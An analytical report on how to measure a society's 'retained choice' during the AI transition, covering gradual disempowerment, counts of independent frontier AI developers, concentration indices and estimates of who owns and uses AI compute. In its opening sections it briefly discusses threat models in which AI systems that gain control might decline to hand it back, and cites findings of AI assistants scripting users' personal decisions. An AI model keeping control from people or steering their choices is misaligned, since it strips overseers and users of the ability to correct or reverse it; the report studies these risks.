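# Measuring Retained Choice During the AI Transition: Candidate Indicators and Their Limits

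## Decide what an indicator of retained choice has to show

Retained choice is the range of futures a society can still reach, together with its ability to choose among them and to reverse a choice. Researchers have begun to worry about losing it because of the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do much of the work and decision-making that people now do. They use names for it such as agency, empowerment and optionality. A society might enter the transition with many possible ways of arranging its economy and government and come out with few, or with no way back to the ones it gave up.

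Nobody can measure retained choice directly, so anyone who wants to track it has to use indicators, measurable things that stand in for it. The five main candidates are the number of independent organisations that develop the most capable AI models, the ownership of the computing power those models need, the capacity of states and the health of democracies, the share of decisions that people hand over to AI, and people's ability to do the work without AI.

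### Options, choosers and the way back

Suppose a hospital runs its admissions, drug charts and staff rota on one software system, and the system fails overnight. The hospital can cope only if it has three separate things. It needs another way of working, such as paper charts or a second supplier. It needs people on duty who understand the alternatives and have the authority to pick one. It also needs staff who can carry out the switch, and it may have none if the last nurses who ran a ward on paper retired three years ago.

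Retained choice has the same three parts at the scale of a society: options that are still open, people able to choose among them, and the ability to reverse a choice. Each can fail while the others look healthy. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, describes in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) how options could disappear without anybody closing them. AI systems that draw up the list of options leave some off, and the people who choose from the list never learn what was missing. Options can also be open but useless to the people who have them. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, which leaves that person with every option but very little choice.

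Under this definition, a society can rely heavily on AI and still retain choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that extensive delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing the systems disappear. A hospital that automates nearly everything but rehearses for a system failure every few months may have more retained choice than one that automates half as much and never rehearses.

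### Why anyone wants to measure it

One reason comes from moral philosophy. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill expects companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains, and asks what society should aim for as that happens. He proposes "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even though nobody can yet describe that future. He compares society to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can still know that a good education keeps options open. He rejects aiming for a blueprint of the ideal society because every generation has been confident in its blueprint and its descendants have found the result obviously wrong. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because the transition will bring many huge problems at once and people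 will need some way to rank them.

MacAskill provisionally lists five conditions for steering. One is preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures remain possible. The others are people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, decision processes that help people realise what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures. The stability condition is in tension with optionality, because a structure that nobody can easily overturn is itself hard to reverse. Retained choice therefore cannot mean that everything stays reversible. A constitution that is difficult to amend may protect more choices than it removes, and an indicator that counted every entrenched rule as a loss would misclassify it.

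Another reason to measure retained choice is that people may lose it without noticing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humans could lose influence gradually, without AI systems suddenly seizing power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarises the idea as people losing their say over the main systems of society bit by bit, as AI comes to outperform human experts in one connected field after another. Part of the reasoning is that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and will have less reason to do so as that need declines. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of influence, which could be permanent.

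Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to undo such a loss. AI systems that held control would have to decide to hand it back, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over, even if they got the chance. And AI systems embedded in many decision-making structures would be costly and complex to remove. Skills can decline and entanglement can grow long before any AI system is in control, so these two are more promising places to look for early signs.

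*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long stall would weaken all of them. Raymond D (2025), who worked with Kulveit on the paper, later collected other objections in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post of research projects with the same main title. They include that people could use aligned AI to solve the problem, that humanity has natural incentives to solve it anyway, and that prosperity may grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. The last is a good objection about living standards, but it does not settle the matter for retained choice, since people can grow richer while losing the means to change course. In the comments on *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, one reader raises a more basic problem, that they could not form a coherent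 model of the scenario that matched the paper's claims. Without an agreed mechanism, it is hard to say which indicators ought to move first.

Measurement is useful despite these objections. If the sceptics are right, good indicators should stay roughly level as AI use spreads, and that would also be worth knowing.

### What researchers have proposed so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggested metrics in three areas:

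- Economic: labour's share of GDP, and beyond it the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- Cultural: the proportion of widely consumed content that AI rather than people mainly created, how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI systems become, and changes in the way culture passes from one group to another.
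- Political: the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy-making and security services, and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes.

The paper suggests these measures but reports no measurements for them. Most of them measure how much AI systems do. The complexity of legislation and the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms come closer to measuring people's ability to choose, the second part of retained choice. None directly measures whether people could reverse a change they had made.

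Later work has not closed the gap. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues found no index or set of indicators designed to track how AI shifts power between groups over time. They proposed a concept for one, but their paper concentrates on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps that a standard handbook on composite indicators recommends. Their index is also meant to measure the power that some actors in and around the AI industry have over others, which differs from retained choice. A society could spread that power quite evenly and still be unable to reverse a decision.

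*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, April 2026) reports that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. It proposes metrics based on the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It also recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and places for deliberation.

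The five candidate indicators were developed for other purposes, in largely separate fields. Economists devised concentration measures for ordinary markets, political scientists built the indices of democracy and state capacity, and research on how people perform without automation owes much to aviation and medicine. No published study appears to have validated any of the five against retained choice itself, and it is not obvious how one could. Validation requires observing retained choice independently of the indicator, and the clearest observation of lost choice is a society that tries to change course and fails, by which time a warning is of little use.

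Researchers often respond by measuring something related that they can observe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, aimed in principle to measure every form of disempowerment but settled on one aspect of individual empowerment because it was tractable. It found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. It also found that the potential for disempowerment in user feedback data rose over time, for reasons that remain uncertain. These findings are useful evidence about individuals, but a country full of such users might still have working courts, several competing AI suppliers and a civil service able to manage without any of those suppliers.

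The candidate indicators may also affect one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants, a method that gathers expert judgements over successive rounds. One anonymous expert described people delegating key activities to the same AI tools, owned by the top two AI companies, which would degrade people's ability to think critically and increase the owners' influence. This is one person's comment, not a finding of the panel, but it is plausible. If it is right, three of the five indicators (delegation, ownership and lost skill) would tend to worsen together, and bad readings on all three would be weaker evidence than three independent warnings.

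### Five tests for any indicator

Without validation, the next best thing is to ask the same questions of every candidate.

1. Is there a causal path from the indicator to retained choice? It should be possible to say, step by step, how a change in the number would alter what people can still do. The hospital's rehearsals pass easily: practice keeps the skill alive, and the skill keeps the wards open during a failure. A count of the paper forms in the storeroom does worse, because forms are no help to staff who cannot use them. Kim and colleagues list a similar mistake among the common pitfalls in measuring power, which is to reduce power to resources such as money.

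2. Is it clear which direction is good? Measures of AI adoption often fail here. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense. Its suggested remedy is to supplement adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use AI in that way. Boudreaux says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, since he can now build simulations he never expected to build, while he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model hands him. A single usage figure would cover both effects. Concentration has the same trouble. Raymond D guesses that putting AI development in one nationalised laboratory would probably lower the risk from AI systems with the wrong goals, because it would ease the race between developers, and would possibly raise the risk of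 a coup.

3. Do the data exist? Someone has to collect them, with a definition that stays put from one reading to the next. The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make is an attractive idea, but a company may not know the figure itself when an executive signs off on a recommendation that an AI system wrote. Raymond D raises the related problem of what to do about things that are important and hard to measure, since leaving them out of a set of indicators silently treats them as fine.

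4. Do the data arrive in time? A reading is useful only while reversal is still possible. If the hospital's annual audit reveals that its last paper-trained nurse left in the spring, the audit is accurate and too late. Because Boudreaux expects no clear, dramatic moment of loss, he puts most weight on trends, and a trend takes several comparable readings to establish. A slow indicator therefore costs more time than the age of its latest figure suggests.

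5. Can people game it? Gaming means improving the reading without improving what it stands for, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. A hospital that announces its rehearsal a month ahead will get a good result and learn little from it. Governments are not neutral here either: Raymond D notes that they might themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence in the long term, which is awkward if they also publish the figures.

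Some of these tests matter more than others. An indicator with no causal path or no agreed good direction is useless, however fresh and complete its data are. An indicator whose data are slow or open to gaming can still be useful if the reader knows about the weakness and has another source to check against.

### Counting holders of unequal size

Several of the candidates come down to asking how many separate hands hold something, and a plain count answers badly when the hands differ in size. The usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which Kim and colleagues cite as an example of an index that became influential because it turns a complicated matter into one number. To calculate it, take each holder's share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

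HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI ranges from near 0, when there are very many tiny holders, to 10,000 (100²), when there is a single owner. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same concentration.

If four firms each hold 25% of a market, the HHI is 4 × 25² = 2,500 and the effective number of firms is 10,000 / 2,500 = 4. The effective number always equals the actual number when shares are equal. If one firm grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the HHI rises to 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200 and the effective number falls to about 1.9. The market still has four firms, but it is about as concentrated as one with two equal firms, because squaring gives large shares extra weight.

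The calculation assumes that the listed holders are independent. If two of the original four equal firms turn out to have the same owner, the true shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, the HHI is 3,750, and the effective number is about 2.7 rather than 4, even though no market share has changed hands. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which holders are independent, and for AI developers that decision is harder than the arithmetic.

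## Count the independent frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Each independent one is a separate source of the technology and a separate group of people deciding how to build it, so a society that comes to dislike one developer's choices can turn to the others. Counting them takes four steps:

1. Set a cut-off for "frontier".
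2. Decide what makes developers independent of each other.
3. Count.
4. Report how the count changes with each choice of cut-off and of independence.

People tend to leave out the last step. On 2026 data, cut-offs that all sound reasonable give anything from 2 developers to 47.

### Set the cut-off

The highest figure comes from the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It included developers regardless of how capable their models were, so a company with a modest model counts as much as OpenAI. The figure is good evidence that many organisations can build a language model, but it doesn't show how many can build a leading one.

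The same brief gives a narrower figure, the number of developers on the "AI Economic Frontier", which it defines as the best performance available at each price. It finds that this number rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A model only has to be the best for its price to be on this frontier, so the count can include developers whose cheap models are far less capable than the leading ones.

Another approach is to fix a level of capability and count everyone who has passed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead over every other model in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first drafted *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), their study of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between the answers of two models. Because the level is fixed, the count rises as latecomers reach a point the leaders passed long ago, and it would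 keep rising even if one company pulled far ahead of everyone else.

The strictest cut-off counts only developers whose models have had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Between March 2023 and 1 September 2026, 18 models in turn held the top score. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic 3 and Google 2.

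The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch's September data also show 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook its own model. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the days in the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Those shares give an effective number of record holders of about 1.5.

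Small score differences and later revisions can also change the count of record holders. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the top score, well inside the margin of error, so the true number of record holders could be four. Epoch also revises old scores as new benchmark results come in. In its May 2026 data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have given Google the record for two weeks from 19 February, but the order is reversed in the September data.

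### Choose how many months behind still counts

Most people who speak of "frontier developers" mean something between holding the record and owning any language model at all. A time window captures this. A developer is within six months of the lead if its best model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released six months earlier. Applying this rule to Epoch's scores for 1 September 2026 fills in the middle of the range:

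| Cut-off | Developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Makes language models for cognitive tasks (OECD) | 47 | April 2026 |
| Within 12 months of the lead (Epoch AI scores) | 10 | 1 September 2026 |
| Within 7 months | 8 | 1 September 2026 |
| On the price-performance frontier (OECD) | 8 | April 2026 |
| Within 6 months | 5 | 1 September 2026 |
| Has ever held the record since March 2023 (Epoch AI scores) | 3 | 1 September 2026 |
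| Within 3 months | 2 | 1 September 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two within three months. Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company Moonshot come in at six months, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek at seven.

A single reading of the six-month count is unreliable. xAI missed the cutoff by 0.07 points, while the 90% confidence interval for its best model is almost four points wide. The date matters just as much. On 1 September, the six-month comparison date fell just before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, a large step up, on 5 March 2026. Four days later, it would have fallen on the release date, and the count would have dropped from five to two if nobody had released a new model in the meantime. A quarterly average is safer than a single day's figure, and the count should always be reported with its date. The September scores don't cover the newer models Anthropic has released since, including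 the one described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The lag of open-weight models is a guide to how many months the window should be. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer or a partner. The lag is therefore roughly the time before a capability leaves the control of the companies that first built it. Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its researchers took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, they re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and they treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs.

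Open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or six if the open model's central score has to be higher than that of the model it is catching up to. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

Other measurements mostly fall in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on that index and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so the 3.4-month figure understates how far it trailed the best closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture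 assembly.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them, so the estimate calls for caution.

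Four to seven months is thus a fair range for the window, but the September count is two at four months and eight at seven. Anyone who reports only one of these counts is taking a position on whether followers matter.

### Decide who is independent

Ownership is the most obvious tie between developers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so the two are one developer. Partial stakes are harder to judge. Korinek and Vipra put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI at close to $14 billion by late 2024, but under the terms of the time, a non-profit was to receive all remaining profits once investors had been repaid an agreed multiple of their investment, and OpenAI had just committed to replace that structure. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to control, so whoever does the count has to read the terms, and reread them when they change. Shared investors also complicate the count, because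 an investor with money in two rivals has less reason to want either to undercut the other, even if it runs neither.

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most developers own, so they rent it from cloud companies, some of which also invest in them and build competing models. Such a supplier can set prices, decide who gets scarce capacity and learn of a rival's plans early. The OECD lists preferential pricing and excluding competitors among the risks of this arrangement. A useful test of independence is whether the developer could replace the supplier before the loss of computing power hurt it. If the median model holds the lead for seven weeks, a developer that needs six months to move its training elsewhere cannot realistically leave.

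A developer can depend on another company's models. Some companies train their models on the outputs of a leader's model, a method called distillation, which can reproduce much of the leader's capability at far lower cost. Others start from a published open-weight model and train it further. Both may look independent on a chart of capability, but their progress would slow if the original developer stopped publishing or blocked access. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf was a customer, not a rival model developer, but Anthropic could also cut off a company that distils its models.

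The last tie between developers is a shared government. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to make Claude Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026, three days after its release, when somebody told the government about a way around its safeguards. Access later returned, but for a time the developer with the capability record could not sell its best model. Of the eight developers within seven months of the lead, five are American and three are Chinese, so a count by jurisdiction gives two.

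To see how these ties shrink a list, suppose eight developers, A to H, clear the cut-off. A and B are subsidiaries of the same company. C and D are separate firms, but both rent nearly all their computing power from E, which holds a large stake in each and trains its own models. F builds every new model by distilling G's models. H has no such ties. A to E are in one country, and F to H are in another.

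| Developers merged if they share | Groups left | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every company counts) | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 8 |
| A controlling owner | AB, C, D, E, F, G, H | 7 |
| Also a supplier that is a major shareholder | AB, CDE, F, G, H | 5 |
| Also a model that one builds on | AB, CDE, FG, H | 4 |
| Also a national government | ABCDE, FGH | 2 |

Even the count of four is slightly too high. If the eight developers started with equal market shares, the merged groups would have unequal shares, so the effective number would be about 3.6.

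The merged counts can mislead in the other direction, because E can stop C but not direct it. If C's staff refuse to build something, E can cut off their computing power but cannot easily make them build it. Merging C with E is therefore right for counting how many separate decisions could halt frontier development, but wrong for counting how many groups are choosing what AI systems will be like. The two purposes need separate counts, because a single "adjusted" figure would hide which one it served.

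### Ask whether followers keep the field open

Goldstein and Salib (2026) think a low count at the very top is nothing to worry about. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they count "three—maybe three and a half—players" at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI), but argue that entry will stay open because following is cheap. A model's capability rises with the computing power used to train it, but by a power law, so each further gain takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took. If one more step costs ten times as much, a company that stops one step short pays a tenth of the leader's bill. Better algorithms also lower the cost of reaching any given level month by month, so a rival can match today's best model about six months later for a fraction of the price. Goldstein and Salib add that a large user base no longer gives the leader a decisive advantage,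 since companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems in virtual environments, and less by collecting more human text.

The evidence supports much of this. OpenAI's 2023 lead did not last, and Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI was among the top three laboratories within 17 months of its founding. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, as one would expect if followers were constantly undercutting leaders.

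But Goldstein and Salib are writing about monopoly, where the harms are high prices and poor quality. They deliberately leave out vertical integration (one company owning several stages of production), and so exclude many of the ties that reduce independence. Retained choice also depends on whether a follower's model gives its owner, or the society using it, any influence over what happens next. A six-month-old model is a good backup for a hospital or a tax office that has fallen out with its supplier, so followers do make switching possible. But they may have little say over the direction of the technology, because the leaders meet each new capability first and decide whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards.

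The value of a lead of several months depends on how people use it. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that the American lead of about seven months over China is critical where models affect national security, because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before the same capabilities spread. If so, the leading companies have a power that followers lack until they catch up. The OECD adds that leaders could offer their most capable models only to selected customers, and that further rapid gains in capability could give a handful of companies a definitive advantage. Followers might then catch up only with the models that leaders chose to sell. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten start-ups in one 2025 programme built their business around AI from the outset, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google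 for their models. Those start-ups could also have used followers' models.

### Decide whether a higher count is better

The case for more developers is that no single company then has the power to decide for everyone what AI systems will do, whom they will serve or what they will refuse. When Windsurf was cut off from Claude, it could still look to other suppliers, which would have been impossible with only one developer. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI could do any cognitive task, a concentrated market would produce an unprecedented accumulation of power, extending well beyond the economy into social and political life.

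The opposing argument is that having more developers makes it harder to stop. In 2026 about 1,337 employees, including senior staff, asked the United States to help them pace AI progress, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter. A company that slows down alone mostly loses its position to a rival, so slowing down takes an agreement, and agreements get harder as parties are added. Three developers form 3 pairs of rivals that must trust each other, eight form 28, and 47 form 1,081.

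How far the other developers lag behind also limits how long a pause agreed by a few leaders could last. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped together, and the five other developers within seven months of the lead kept advancing at the leaders' previous pace, those five would catch up within about seven months. The pause would then need their agreement too. It could last longer if the followers depend on distilling the leaders' models, because they would slow down when the leaders did. Such dependence lowers the count of independent developers but may make a pause easier to keep.

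The argument for having fewer developers has a weakness. A group small enough to agree to slow down is also small enough to agree on other things, including terms that benefit only its members. It can also end the pause whenever it likes, and the public has no more say in that than it had in starting it. The employees turned to a government, which can bind every company in its territory, however many there are. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows that the US government can act within days. For a pause, the number of governments involved may therefore matter more than the number of companies. However, this route gives the choice to whoever controls those governments, so its value depends on how accountable they are.

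People who favor many frontier developers and people who favor few both want to retain choice, but they emphasize different parts of it. Having many developers protects the range of options and the number of people choosing among them, while having few can protect the ability to stop and reverse course. Which matters more depends largely on whether one expects the worst outcomes to come from a single actor imposing its will or from a race that nobody can leave. A count of one looks bad on either view, since a lone developer can slow down or speed up again without anyone's agreement. A few more developers add real alternatives and make coordination only modestly harder. Beyond that, the gains probably shrink while the number of parties to any agreement keeps growing, though nobody has measured the point at which the added difficulty outweighs the gains.

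For this reason, a tracker should not treat a rise in the count as good or a fall as bad. It would be more informative if it published the count next to an estimate of the smallest group whose agreement would be enough to slow the frontier for a year. On the September 2026 figures, a year's pause would need the agreement of roughly the ten developers in the 12-month window, or of two governments.

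The same dispute applies to computing power. When many organisations own it, no single owner can dictate who gets to build AI, but a limit is easier to agree on and enforce when there are few owners.

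## Measure who owns and who uses computing power

An AI chip can belong to one company, run a second company's model, be based on a third company's design and be located in a country whose laws none of its users helped to make. Each of these relationships gives somebody some control over compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Most published figures cover only ownership, which is a reasonable place to start because companies have to account for the money they spend on chips.

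### Estimate who owns the chips

The main public source is again Epoch AI, whose ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* builds up an estimate in four steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type every maker has sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and the average price of a chip.
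2. Allocate those chips to owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending.
3. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of operations.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and report the median and the middle 90% of results.

The second step takes the most judgement. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not each one's share. Analysts' estimates for 2024 are about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch checked these against what the companies spent. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

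Epoch also corrects for the discounts large buyers get. If these buyers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them (1 − hd) / (1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at 50% and d at 10%, that is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 6% more chips.

Epoch uses simpler rules for other owners. It assigns all TPU chips to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to a single category for Chinese customers. It estimates the holdings of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, from the chip counts and electrical capacity the company reports.

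The third step converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's maximum speed by that of an H100. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Google's TPUv7 about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million, nearly 4 million of it in TPUs. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

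That series ends with the last quarter of 2025 because the data for early 2026 was not final when Epoch AI did the analysis. Epoch's sales figures are more recent (*The finances of AI* lists an update on 24 November 2026), but they don't show who bought the chips.

The shares could have moved either way since. Nvidia reported that customers outside the largest five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, which points to a lower figure. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those third-quarter shipments equal a tenth of the world's 2025 stock and would raise the figure if the chips went to Google. But some are going to Anthropic, so TPUs can no longer all be counted as Google's.

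### Know where the ownership data is weak

Epoch AI's data doesn't capture every chip, and its coverage before 2023 is thin. Epoch has no full breakdown of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, which it files under "Other". That category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and many of the projects sponsored by governments outside the United States. Epoch also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

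Epoch AI defines ownership informally. Its *FAQ* says the aim is to describe which companies control compute, so Epoch assigns a data centre with several owners to the best-known one. For example, it counts all of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it.

Epoch AI first reported that the five companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60%. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch corrected the data on 15 April 2026 because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from "Other", which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e. Adding a million back to the present total would lower the companies' share from 71% to about 68%, so this error probably accounts for most of the difference. The share rose in both versions, but the correction of about four points is half as large as the eight-point rise since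 early 2024. Anyone using the series should compare quarters only within one edition.

A deeper problem with the H100e is that it measures a chip's peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, while running a model for many users also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch's Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A Russian news article on the same finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of agent-running capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak compute.

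Switching to this unit would therefore roughly halve the combined weight of all other chips, including the TPUs that make up most of Google's holding, so Google's share would probably fall. But the newer unit is also theoretical. When Epoch tested a leading Blackwell chip on a real model, it reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch considers the H100e most accurate for training, so it remains the better unit for judging who could build a frontier model.

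### Turn the shares into a concentration index

Someone who knows only that Google has 25% and that the five together have 71% can still estimate the HHI, the concentration index. Suppose the other four share their 46% equally, at 11.5% each, and that the remaining 29% is so scattered that its squares add almost nothing:

HHI = 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The effective number of owners is 10,000 / 1,154, or about 8.7.

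Epoch's estimates allow a better calculation. The five shares are roughly 25%, 17%, 12.5%, 11.5% and 5%, and their squares (625 + 289 + 156 + 132 + 25) sum to about 1,228. The effective number falls to 8.1 because the four smaller shares are far from equal, with Microsoft's more than three times Oracle's.

The scattered 29% is still an assumption. The table shows how the result changes if fewer owners hold it.

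| Who holds the other 29% | HHI | Effective owners |
|---|---|---|
| Very many tiny owners | 1,228 | 8.1 |
| Ten equal owners | 1,312 | 7.6 |
| As many owners the size of CoreWeave as will fit | 1,349 | 7.4 |
| Three equal owners | 1,508 | 6.6 |
| One owner | 2,069 | 4.8 |

Epoch's data nearly rules out the last two rows. CoreWeave held about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 4.3% of the total, and Epoch thinks it is probably the sixth-largest owner. If so, no owner in the remaining 29% is larger than CoreWeave, and the effective number lies between 7.4 and 8.1. An error in Google's share would matter more than this gap in coverage. If Google had 30%, the square of its share would rise from 625 to 900.

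In 2023, American competition authorities set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at an HHI of 1,800. Compute ownership is well below that. But the threshold is meant for judging mergers, and it has no bearing on whether a society could take its AI systems back from the companies that host them.

### Ask who uses the chips

Epoch credits rented chips to the company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so they barely appear in the ownership data even though they are among the world's largest users of computing power.

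Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) separately estimates the compute that five American laboratories used for research, training and running their models. The last column below divides each median estimate by 16 million H100e, Epoch's working estimate of the chips installed and running at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
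|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The evidence behind these rows varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch converted that power into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling. A check based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million, very close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figure depends largely on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, so Epoch allowed for more error. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to estimate how much of the parent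 company's compute reaches the laboratory, because much of it serves advertising systems or cloud customers.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) omits the Chinese laboratories entirely and attributes this to Epoch's greater familiarity with the American industry.

Epoch AI's rougher estimate from May, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), was that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running compute and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. The September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million.

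The laboratories' shares depend on how long chips take to install. Epoch's estimate of 16 million running chips assumes that chips start running one quarter after sale. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running, OpenAI's share rises to 15% and the five laboratories' combined share rises to 51%. Dividing by all 20 million chips sold gives 9% and 31%. Headlines about the laboratories' share should state which chip total they use.

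Use looks far less concentrated than ownership by these figures. The effective number of users would be about 31 if everyone outside the five laboratories were a tiny user. That is an upper limit, because Google and Meta also use a great deal of compute outside their laboratories. The effective number among the five laboratories alone is about 4.5, which is more relevant to who decides what frontier models will be like.

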